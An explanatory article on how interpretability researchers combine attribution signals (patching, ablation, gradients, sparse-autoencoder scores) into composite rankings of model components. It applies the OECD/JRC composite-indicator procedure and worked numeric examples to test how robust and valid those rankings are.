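# Checking the Robustness of Composite Attribution Scores in Interpretability Research

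## What a composite attribution score is and why its ranking needs checking

A composite attribution score is a single number that combines two or more measures of how much one part of a neural network matters to the network's output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to rank the parts of a model. They then examine, edit or remove the highest- or lowest-ranked parts.

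Each measure that goes into the score is an attribution signal, with one number per item. The items are usually components, meaning any parts of a model that a researcher can rank, such as neurons, attention heads (units that move information between positions in the input), learned features or connections. To rank the items, the researcher has to choose the signals, put them on a common scale, weight them and choose a rule for combining them. One complete set of these choices is a construction. Several constructions are usually defensible, and they may rank the items differently. Official statisticians have the same problem when they rank countries by innovation or competitiveness, and they have developed procedures for handling it.

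### Three measures of three attention heads

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a model that predicts a value for a new table row from labelled example rows. The part they examined has three attention heads in each of 18 layers. On a synthetic task where the right answer is a·b + c, they measured the heads in three ways:

- Activation patching puts a head's normal activation (its numerical output) back into a run on a corrupted input and records how far the prediction recovers. The peak values for heads 0, 1 and 2 were 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228, in standard deviations.
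- Ablation removes a head's contribution and records how far the prediction moves. The peaks were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.076.
- Attention entropy is the spread of a head's attention, and a low value means that the head attends to few places. The minimum values were 0.22, 0.61 and 0.21.

Head 0 ties with head 2 under patching but comes last under ablation, where head 2 has about five times the effect of either other head. The rankings differ because patching tests whether restoring a head recovers the prediction, while ablation tests whether removing it harms the prediction. In layer 0, head 0 attends about as narrowly as head 2 but has almost no ablation effect, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention does not make a head necessary.

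They kept the three measures apart. Suppose another researcher wants one ranking and averages them, after replacing entropy with one minus entropy so that a high value always counts as important. The researcher could divide each measure by its highest value, or use min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The average could be the ordinary arithmetic mean or the geometric mean (here the cube root of the product), which penalises a low value on any one measure. That makes four constructions, all with equal weights:

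| Scaling | Average | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of highest value | Arithmetic | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Min-max | Arithmetic | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Share of highest value | Geometric | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Min-max | Geometric | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Head 2 comes first in every construction because it is highest or joint highest on all three measures. The order of the other two is much less stable. Head 0 leads head 1 by 0.65 in one construction and ties with it in another. A reader who saw only one row of the table could not know this, and a list of several hundred components leaves far more room for such changes.

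### The main attribution signals

Let x be the input of interest and x′ a contrasting input that leads to a different output. The component's activation on x is h(x). The number m summarises the output. In language models, m is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for a right next token minus its raw score for a wrong one. The gradient ∂m/∂h is the rate at which m changes when h changes slightly.

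The last column of the table below gives each formula's value for a toy component with h(x) = 2 and h(x′) = 0. The component's output m equals h up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger h.

| Signal | Formula | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | h(x) · ∂m/∂h at x | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (h(x) − h(x′)) · average of ∂m/∂h on the straight line from x′ to x | 1 |
| Activation patching | m on x, minus m on x with h set to h(x′) | 1 |
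| Attribution patching | (h(x) − h(x′)) · ∂m/∂h at x, or at x′ | 0 or 2 |
| Zero ablation | m on x, minus m on x with h set to 0 | 1 |
| Activation size | average absolute value of h(x) | 2 |

Gradient times activation gives 0 here because the output has levelled off at h = 2, even though the component produced all of the output. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged, so *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) takes the absolute value of gradient times activation. If a head scores +2 on one input and −2 on another, its average is 2 with absolute values and 0 without them.

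Activation patching measures a component's actual effect, but it needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026). The gradient can be taken at either input, but in the toy case neither choice gives the true effect of 1. *HydraHead* (2026) treats the approximation as accurate enough for picking the top heads but not for measuring absolute effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares it with full patching on the language model Llama-3.1-70B and concludes that the two methods' complete rankings are not interchangeable.

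Ablation also has different versions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle-physics classifier, scores each head by the drop in mean logit difference when the head's output is set to zero. In the toy case, zero ablation and patching agree only because h(x′) is 0. If h(x′) were 1, patching would give 0 and zero ablation would still give 1. Activation size is the only signal that contains no information about the output.

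Attribution to input features, such as the words of a text or the pixels of an image, has a similar, well-known problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines a feature's absence and what it compares the input with. The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.) The survey doesn't cover the internal components of models, but the toy case shows the same kind of dependence on such choices there.

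### Circuits, faithfulness and two kinds of ranking

Researchers often use a ranking of components to find a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. They keep the top-ranked components, ablate the rest and check that the model can still do the task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that this check does not single out one circuit. They compared two versions of a model that predicts steps in formal proofs. The versions shared many of their top ten heads when ties between equal scores were broken by a fixed rule, but far fewer when ties were broken at random.

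Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does, as measured by some stated test. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give the version that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses. Keep the k highest-ranked components, replace the activations of all the others with those from the contrasting input, and compute

Faith(k) = (m with k kept − m with none kept) / (m with all kept − m with none kept).

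If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −4 with nothing kept and 2 with the circuit kept, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may produce a larger logit difference than the whole model.

One of the two rankings in this work orders the components inside a model, and researchers who rely on it when it is wrong will study the wrong part of the network. Arora and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Their method and several others score head 6 in layer 9 highly, while integrated gradients and even direct causal interventions rank it among the lowest.

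The other ranking orders the attribution methods, and an error in it leads researchers to choose the wrong tool. The MIB leaderboard uses each method's ranking of components to build circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model, measures their faithfulness, and scores the method by the area under the resulting curve, averaged over models and tasks. The method of Arora and colleagues leads by a wide margin, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, but this score also depends on design choices. Arora and colleagues point out that large circuits dominate the area, so even a random ordering scores about 0.25. On an alternative measure that gives small circuits more weight, their standard method beats integrated gradients for some types of component and falls slightly behind it for others.

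### The ten steps of the OECD Handbook

In official statistics, the equivalent of a composite attribution score is a composite indicator, which combines several indicators into one index, usually to rank countries. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Index builders still rely on it, and *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) calls it the foundational reference framework. The Handbook sets out ten steps, each with a counterpart in attribution work.

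| Step | For a country index | For an attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define the concept and its parts | State what "important" means: necessary to the behaviour, able to restore it, or merely active |
| 2. Data selection | Choose relevant, sound indicators | Choose the signals, the inputs and the replacement value for ablation |
| 3. Missing data | Estimate the gaps and the reliability of the estimates | Use gradient estimates where full patching costs too much, and measure their error |
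| 4. Multivariate analysis | Study how the indicators relate to each other | Check whether two signals largely repeat each other |
| 5. Normalisation | Put the indicators on a common scale | Choose a scaling and look for extreme values |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Choose weights and a combining rule | Decide how far a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Vary the choices and trace the effects | Do the same for the ranks of components or methods |
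| 8. Back to the data | Break each country's score into its indicators | Show which signals put each top component there |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compare the index with outside measures | Test the top components with an intervention that is not part of the score |
| 10. Visualisation | Present the results clearly and accurately | Publish rank ranges and the separate signals beside the score |

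Many indices of sustainable development include gross domestic product (GDP). Step 9 of the OECD Handbook tells builders to remove it before correlating the index with GDP, because otherwise the index correlates partly with itself. A composite attribution score has the same weakness if it includes single-component ablation and is then tested by ablating the top components.

### Robustness and validity

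Step 7 contains two analyses that are easy to confuse. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the scores and ranks under many reasonable constructions to see how far they move. For the three heads of TabPFN, it would show that head 2 always comes first and that head 0's lead over head 1 ranges from 0 to 0.65. Sensitivity analysis divides that movement among the choices that cause it. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean reduces the lead by only 0.07 when the researcher divides by the highest value, but by the full 0.65 under min-max scaling. The effect of the combining rule therefore depends on the scaling, which a researcher could miss by varying one choice at a time.

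Both analyses concern robustness, which is whether the ranking persists when the construction of the score changes. Validity is whether the top-ranked components really matter most in the sense the researcher has defined. The OECD Handbook states that robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite. A sound theoretical framework has to come first.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the gap in language models. It ranks the neuron rows of Llama-3.1-8B by several signals, computed first from 8 text samples and then from 128. A row is the set of weights that produces one output dimension of a layer. Activation size gave almost the same ranking both times (Spearman correlation 0.994). Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the network, was less stable (0.913).

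They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each signal ranked least important. If a ranking is right, this should do little harm. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 830 with relevance propagation and 98 with integrated gradients. With activation size, the most repeatable of the three rankings, it reached 139,874, which shows that this ranking had placed rows the model needed among the least important.

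Eswar and colleagues varied the amount of data, not how the score was constructed, so their result does not show how often a ranking that survives many constructions is wrong. But a ranking can be wrong and still hardly change with the weights if every signal in the composite misses the same information.

### How far AI research uses these methods

AI researchers have used this literature mainly to score companies and countries. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 indicators and recommended the OECD/JRC Handbook as an introduction to the subject. They wrote that indexes are "not common in AI", but compared them to benchmarks, which the field uses all the time.

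*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks jurisdictions by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, goes further and tests its formula. Moving the two largest weights by five percentage points left the rank correlation with the original ranking above 0.99. The top two and bottom two jurisdictions also kept their places under geometric averaging. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) borrows in the other direction, drawing on explainable AI to justify index scores with if-then rules.

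Interpretability researchers have so far covered parts of the Handbook's procedure. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for attributions to input features, and Sheng and Fu recommend what a circuit study should report. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) compares a two-signal score with each signal alone. As of December 2026, however, no interpretability paper appears to have applied the full procedure to a composite attribution score.

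## How researchers combine attribution signals now

Researchers mostly combine attribution signals by averaging or multiplying them. Some work on language models instead applies the signals one after another as filters. Several of the scores described here rank inputs, such as genes or retrieved documents, rather than model components, but they involve the same choices of signals, scaling, weights and combining rule.

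### A weighted average of ranks

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) built a consensus score to find proteins that matter in breast cancer. They trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a network, to tell tumour samples from normal tissue by gene activity. The links were known interactions between proteins. They then applied four attribution methods: saliency (the gradient of the output with respect to each gene's activity), integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the network that preserves the prediction.

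The raw values of these methods differ greatly in size, so Higgins and colleagues replaced each value with its percentile rank among all proteins. They left out GNNExplainer and averaged the rest, with half weight on relevance propagation:

Consensus = (integrated gradients + saliency + 0.5 · relevance propagation) / 2.5

A protein with percentile ranks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 gets (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 2.5 = 0.68.

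The weights are based on results for four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Integrated gradients gave proteins next to these genes 4.4 to 11.2 times as much attribution, on average, as other proteins. Saliency was better at ranking the neighbours above the rest of the network, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for integrated gradients and 0.5 for chance. Relevance propagation did moderately well on both measures.

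The final ranking needs one more formula. Integrated gradients gave the four genes themselves no attribution at all, while their direct neighbours had a lot. Higgins and colleagues therefore score each protein by its surroundings:

Hub score = (average one step away + average two steps away) / (2 · average three or more steps away)

They also ran a grid search, which tries many sets of weights and keeps the best. It settled on 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for saliency and zero for the other two methods. On the same scale, the original weights were 0.40 for integrated gradients, 0.40 for saliency and 0.20 for relevance propagation. The four genes had these ranks among about 11,000 proteins:

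| Gene | Integrated gradients alone | Original consensus | Consensus after grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

The search raised the ranks of BRCA1 and MYC and left those of the other two genes unchanged. Integrated gradients alone still ranks ESR1 and MYC higher than either consensus does. Higgins and colleagues suggest that relevance propagation got zero weight because it may repeat what integrated gradients measures.

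These ranks are weak evidence for the formula. Higgins and colleagues based both the original weights and the hub score on what they saw in the same four genes, and they do not state what quantity the grid search maximised. A fairer test would use cancer genes that played no part in the design.

The hub score can also be unstable. TP53 scores 50 with integrated gradients and 983 with the original consensus. Percentile ranks cannot exceed 1, so a score of 983 means the average in the denominator was about 0.001 or less. With a denominator that small, a slight change in the ranks can greatly change the score.

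In one of two further checks, Higgins and colleagues tested whether proteins rank highly merely because they have many links. In a linear regression, the number of links explained 19.6% of the variance in the hub score for integrated gradients but only 2.3% for each consensus, and they conclude that the consensus reduces this bias. However, their main measure was Spearman correlation, which was 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.69 for the original consensus and 0.79 for the tuned one. The score is meant to rank proteins, so the rank correlation is more relevant, and by that measure tuning made the dependence on links stronger.

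Removing the linear effect of links from the scores moved MYC from 151st to 869th in the original consensus but only from 54th to 58th in the tuned one. The two sets of weights give the same result for TP53 and nearly the same for ESR1, but their adjusted ranks for MYC differ by about 800 places.

The other check covered what the top 100 proteins do in the cell. The consensus lists contained more proteins from immune and growth-factor pathways with known links to cancer, while integrated gradients alone mostly picked out proteins involved in protein synthesis. This makes the consensus more biologically plausible, but showing that the model relies on those proteins would require removing them from the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

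### A weighted sum based on intuition

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for AI agents that call outside tools, such as a news search or a company database, before they answer. The score ranks the tools' results by how much each one shaped the answer. It uses the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The reasoning steps in the table are those linked to the result in the record of the agent's run.

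| Signal | Definition | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer similarity | Similarity of the result to the final answer | 0.40 |
| Average relevancy | Mean similarity of the result to each linked reasoning step | 0.30 |
| Persistence | Share of linked steps with a similarity above 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Structural proximity | 1 / (1 + number of linked steps) | 0.10 |

The score is the weighted sum of the raw values. Anbalagan and colleagues treat similarity to the answer as the strongest sign of influence, followed by the other three in order. They acknowledge choosing the weights by intuition. They call the four signals orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but average relevancy and persistence summarise the same list of similarities and together account for half the total weight.

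Some results have no linked reasoning steps, so their average relevancy and persistence are zero whatever they contain. For those results, the formula moves the weight of these two signals to answer similarity and proximity, which then have weights of 0.80 and 0.20. In a career-advice example, a student's social-media profile had an answer similarity of 0.68 and a proximity of 1, so its score was 0.80 · 0.68 + 0.20 · 1 = 0.74, which counts as "High". The default weights would have given 0.40 · 0.68 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.37, which counts as "Low".

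The adjustment applies to each result separately, so two results in the same list can have different weights. Proximity is always 1 for results with no linked steps, so answer similarity alone determines their order relative to each other.

To check the ranking, Anbalagan and colleagues removed either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked tool in three scenarios and ran the agent again. The new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top tool and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom one. This supports the two ends of the ranking but provides little evidence about the order in between. In the investment scenario, for example, the four tools' scores all lay between 0.66 and 0.70. Anbalagan and colleagues left testing the score with fewer signals to future work.

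### Products of two signals

When researchers multiply signals instead of averaging them, the ranking doesn't depend on the units of each signal. If all of one signal's values become ten times as large, every product does too, and the ranking stays the same. Multiplying also gives a score of zero to any item with zero on either signal.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a product to rank features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The vision model they study represents an image as a set of patches plus one summary vector, and they trained separate autoencoders on the patches and on the summary. For each feature of the summary, they wanted to find the patch features that support it. A patch feature's score is

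Score = sum over the relevant patches of |activation · sensitivity|,

where sensitivity is the rate at which the summary feature changes when the patch moves slightly in the patch feature's direction. This is gradient times activation, applied to autoencoder features. Gu and colleagues chose it to find features that are both present in the image and influential, and they take absolute values to prevent cancellation.

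The ranking differs a lot from a ranking by sensitivity alone. These are four of the top eight patch features for one summary feature:

| Rank by product | Average activation | Average sensitivity | Rank by sensitivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.004 | 146 |
| 3 | 59 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.003 | 203 |

The feature in second place has half the sensitivity of the one in third place but four times the activation.

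Gu and colleagues compared the two rankings by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along the selected features and measuring the response. When they picked 128 features by sensitivity alone, 96% were inactive in the relevant patches. Sensitivity alone did slightly better with a few features, but with more features, steering along those picked by the product changed the intended summary feature more selectively.

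In another test, pushing features at the top of the product ranking changed the summary feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. The top features received larger pushes, but their effect per unit of push was still about ten times as large.

They did not test activation alone, so it is unclear how much sensitivity adds. The same patch feature ranks first for all three summary features they break down in detail, and in the example above it has by far the highest activation. Activation may therefore determine much of the ranking.

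Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, derive their product instead of choosing it. They ask which earlier parts of a language model determine whether a neuron in a feed-forward layer becomes active. The neuron's input is a sum of contributions. Each contribution equals an earlier component's activation c times an alignment a, which measures how well that component's output weights match the neuron's input weights. The alignment is constant, so the variance of the contribution is

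Var(a · c) = a² · Var(c).

A component with alignment 0.5 and activation variance 4 scores 0.5² · 4 = 1, while one with alignment 1 and variance 0.5 scores 0.5. Measuring influence by variance leaves no weights to choose. However, because the score treats each component separately, it omits the covariance between contributions that rise and fall together, which also adds to the variance of the neuron's input.

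Knittel and Pfister tested the ranking on four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They kept a neuron's top-ranked inputs, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked whether the altered inputs still predicted when the neuron was active. When they kept 5% of the inputs, the AUC was above 0.9 in most layers.

They also tested each factor alone in the middle layer of each model. Alignment alone did almost as well as the product in three GPT-2 models, but the product was visibly better in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen. Variance alone was much worse than the product in every model. Most of the score's performance therefore comes from alignment.

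Some scores in language-model research use simpler products and ratios. *NEAT* (2025), a method for linking neurons to concepts, includes two among its baselines. One multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector. The other divides the activation by a token's rank, so a drop from first to second place halves the score, as halving the activation would.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) divides a feature's effect on a chosen objective by an estimate of how much removing the feature disturbs the model's whole output. Over 303 feature ablations in the language model Pythia-410M, this ratio had a correlation of 0.935 with the selected token's fraction of the change in probability, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. Attribution patching correlated more strongly with the absolute size of the effect,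 at 0.987 compared with 0.525 for the ratio. Dividing by the disturbance changes what the ranking measures, so neither score is better in general.

### Averages of explainers and of models

In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) combine two common attribution methods as one step in a fairness metric that measures whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different demographic groups, such as Black women and white men. The methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input.

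To make attribution methods comparable, some researchers first divide each method's values by the sum of their absolute values, keeping the signs. This is called signed L1 scaling, and it turns values of 6, −3 and 1 into 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. They then take a convex combination of the scaled values, which is a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1. They expect the averaging to reduce the instability of any single method. The user can set the weights or optimise them to reflect each method's reliability.

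Popoola and Sheppard compared SHAP alone, LIME alone and an equal mix of the two on one dataset of personal incomes. SHAP gave the largest disparity between groups and LIME the smallest. The mix's disparity was below the midpoint of the two, which they take as evidence that averaging stabilises explanations.

Averaging explanations limits instability. When the input changes slightly, the averaged explanation can move no further than the weighted mean of the distances that the separate explanations move, even if both explanations are wrong.

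Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average across models as well as methods. They train a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which labels a case by the most similar known cases) on the same data. They use a different attribution method for each model, scale each vector of attributions to length 1 and take the plain average. Before averaging, they reverse the signs of a model's attributions if it predicts a different class from the other two.

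They chose the average because it shrinks a feature's score when the sign differs between models. As a drawback, they note that values of v, v and −2v average to zero even though the feature is important in all three models.

Vascotto and colleagues measured robustness by using Spearman correlation to compare each case's explanation with those of slightly altered versions of the case. The average was less robust than the best single model on all five datasets. On a dataset of white wines, it scored 66.7%, against 93.0% for the neural network and 66.6% for the random forest, the least robust of the three models. Vascotto and colleagues accept this lower robustness in exchange for a more cautious explanation.

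The result is also harder to interpret than an average of several methods on one model. It describes what three models have in common, so a researcher who wants to know how the neural network works would learn more from that network's own attributions.

### Choosing sparse-autoencoder features in language models

Researchers who steer language models with sparse-autoencoder features must choose a few features from thousands. Several compare signals or apply them in sequence instead of averaging them.

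*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, which is high when the feature responds strongly to particular tokens, and an output score, which is high when the feature has the matching effect on the model's output. One feature had a high input score of 0.82 because it responded to tokens such as "primary", but strong steering with it only made the model repeat the word "school". Averaging the two scores would have given this feature credit for its input score, which doesn't help with steering. Selecting features by output score improved steering two- to threefold.

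Even signals of the same general type can select different features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares two signals based on the model's output: the output score and the change in the model's confidence in a token. For the same number of features, selecting by change in confidence gave better steering in all three language models.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies two cut-offs instead of weights. It ranks features by a "composite contrast score", which is how often a feature is active on task prompts minus how often it is active on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then discards every feature whose effect on the output is below 0.01. A feature ranked 301st is excluded however strong its effect on the output, while a weighted average could have let the effect make up for the low rank.

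*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) combines a score with similarity between features. An autoencoder sometimes splits one concept across several similar features, and some of these may score low. The method therefore takes a pool of high-scoring features, starts with the highest-scoring one, and adds each feature's nearest neighbours within the pool. The size of the pool and the number of neighbours affect the selection as weights would.

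*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a strong reason to be careful about adding such signals. It compares an attribution and an estimated coefficient with the measured effect of slight steering. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and almost exactly the right size. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large, and in the four models tested it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. If the two were simply added, the coefficient would determine nearly the whole ranking. Rescaling would fix the difference in size but not the wrong signs.

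### Which choices researchers tested

The table below covers six composite scores from the sections on averages, sums and products. We chose the ones whose construction and checks the researchers describe in most detail. A choice counts as tested if the researchers reported results for at least one alternative. Using one signal alone counts as a test of the signals, not of the weights. Scaling does not count as a choice for the two products, and Knittel and Pfister's formula also leaves no choice of weights or combining rule.

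Researchers usually checked whether the signals were worth combining, but only Higgins and colleagues tried other weights for the same signals. None reported results under a different scaling or combining rule, although changing those two choices was enough to erase head 0's lead over head 1 in the TabPFN example.

| Score | Signals | Scaling | Weights | Combining rule | Choices tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
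| Higgins and colleagues | Three attribution methods: tested | Percentile ranks: not tested | 1, 1 and 0.5: tested | Average: not tested | 2 of 4 |
| Anbalagan and colleagues | Four measures from the agent's run: not tested | None: not tested | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10: not tested | Sum: not tested | 0 of 4 |
| Gu and colleagues | Activation and sensitivity: tested | Not needed | Equal: not tested | Product: not tested | 1 of 3 |
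| Knittel and Pfister | Alignment and variance: tested | Not needed | Follow from the derivation | Follows from the derivation | 1 of 1 |
| Popoola and Sheppard | SHAP and LIME: tested | Signed L1: not tested | Equal: not tested | Average: not tested | 1 of 4 |
| Vascotto and colleagues | Attributions from three models: tested | Length 1: not tested | Equal: not tested | Average: not tested | 1 of 4 |
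| Share tested | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 20 |

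## Deciding what the score should measure and whether to combine at all

A composite attribution score needs a target, which is the quantity that a perfect score would equal. The OECD Handbook puts choosing the target first because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". It advises builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the indicators they already have. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* says that defining the concept and its indicators can take up to two thirds of the total time.

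Before choosing signals, a researcher can name the experiment that would measure the target directly if computing time were unlimited. A signal then belongs in the score only if it helps estimate the result of that experiment. Without this step, researchers may choose signals because they are easy to get, since one forward and one backward pass give activations and gradients for every component.

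### Three possible targets

| Target | Direct experiment | Signals that estimate it | Signals that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the output if removed | Ablate the component and record the change in the output | Integrated gradients, attribution patching | Activation size |
| Usefulness for steering | Push the activation by a set amount and record whether the output changes as intended | Output score; the gradient, for small pushes | Input score |
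| Relevance to a human reader | Give people a description of the component and test whether they can predict when it is active | Input score, attention entropy | Ablation effect, gradient |

The toy component from the first section, with an activation of 2 and an output that levels off at 1, shows how much the first two targets can differ. Removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it matters a great deal by that target. Raising its activation changes nothing, and neither does lowering it by less than 1, so it is nearly useless for steering. The gradient at the input is 0, which is the exact effect of a small push but misses the removal effect entirely.

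Relevance to a reader can differ from both. The sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to "primary" would be easy to describe, but it was useless for steering.

The OECD Handbook warns against a similar mixture in country indices. An innovation index might combine an input, such as research spending, with an output, such as the number of new products. If the index is meant to show innovation performance, then by the Handbook's reasoning it should include only the outputs, or express them per unit of input. Activation size is like research spending because it measures how active a component is, not what the activity achieves.

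Of the three TabPFN heads, head 1 ranks very slightly ahead of head 0 by removal effect but behind it by attention entropy, so the order of the last two depends on the choice of target. None of the three measures tests steering. Activation patching comes closest because it inserts an activation and records the response, but it inserts only values that the model produces on ordinary inputs.

### Repeated readings and different quantities

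Some signals are noisy readings of one quantity, and others measure different quantities. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, describe the same distinction in economics. Answers to a financial quiz are reflective indicators, because a person's financial literacy produces them, along with luck and effort. The assets a household owns are formative indicators, because together they make up its wealth. Millimet and Paloyo list four contrasts, which they take from earlier marketing research:

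| | Reflective | Formative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of cause | The quantity produces the indicators | The indicators produce the quantity |
| Can one indicator replace another? | Yes | No |
| Must the indicators correlate? | Yes | No |
| Do they share causes and consequences? | Yes | Not necessarily |

The ablation effects of one head on two random halves of the test prompts are reflective, meaning that they measure the same property. Either could replace the other, and any difference between them is noise. A head's ablation effect and its input score fail all the tests for reflective measures. A head can be necessary but hard to describe, and in that case better measurement would not make the two numbers agree.

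They may not fit the formative model either, since it is unclear what single property they would produce. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) separate two cases that researchers often treat as one. In the first, the variables cause what is being measured. Losing a job and getting divorced cause stress, for example, so a study can estimate the size of each effect. In the second, a composite combines variables that need not share a concept, and its coefficients are only weights that someone chose.

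With weights of that kind, averaging expresses a value judgement. Suppose head A scores 0.9 for removal effect and 0.3 for readability, while head B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. More data cannot settle which head should rank higher, because both heads' values are already exact. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli make the same point about the Human Development Index. Its choice of three dimensions (income, education and life expectancy) and the decision to treat them as equally important are both normative.

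### When averaging reduces error

Averaging can reduce noise when the signals all measure the same quantity. If each of k signals equals the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/k. *Measurement Scales*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this reduction in error as the main reason for using multiple-item scales and adds that a formative index lacks this property.

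If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left with 4 signals | With 100 signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.8, going from 4 signals to 100 achieves almost nothing. Averaging also leaves any bias that all the signals share.

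Even when two signals have independent errors, averaging them can be worse than using the better one alone if the other is much noisier. With error variances of 1 and 9, the plain average has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the better signal. The plain average is better only if the noisier signal has less than three times the error variance of the other.

Millimet and Paloyo consider independent errors unlikely in many applications. They also prove that when a linear index stands in for an unobserved variable in a multiple regression, no choice of weights guarantees consistent estimates of all the coefficients. The theorem applies when a researcher uses a composite attribution score as one of several variables to explain a model's behaviour, but it does not cover rankings.

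Gradient-based signals often share errors because they use the same derivative. In the toy component, gradient times activation and attribution patching at the input x both give 0 instead of 1, so their average is 0. Adding integrated gradients, which correctly gives 1, raises the average only to 0.33, so a researcher would do better to use integrated gradients alone.

Errors in gradients taken at different points can cancel. Attribution patching gives 0 at x and 2 at the contrasting input x′, and the average is 1, which is the true effect. But the errors cancel only because the output levels off halfway between the two inputs. If it levelled off at an activation of 0.5, the true effect would be 0.5 and the average would still be 1.

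Ablation can share errors with gradients too. Suppose two components each have activation 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. The gradient is also 0 for both, because their sum is above the cap. If the target is each component's contribution to the task, both methods give the wrong answer for the same reason, so their agreement is not evidence that the components are unimportant.

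A high correlation between two signals does not show that averaging them will help. They may agree because both are accurate or because both make the same mistakes. To tell which, a researcher can measure the effects of a random sample of components directly by experiment, put the signals and the measurements on a common scale, subtract the measured effects from each signal, and correlate the errors.

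### One ranking or separate columns

Statisticians disagree about whether to combine signals that measure different things. Saisana (2023), in *20 lessons from 20 years*, contrasts a composite indicator with a scoreboard, which presents indicators of a common concept separately. The OECD Handbook describes "aggregators", who think a summary number can capture something real and attract attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

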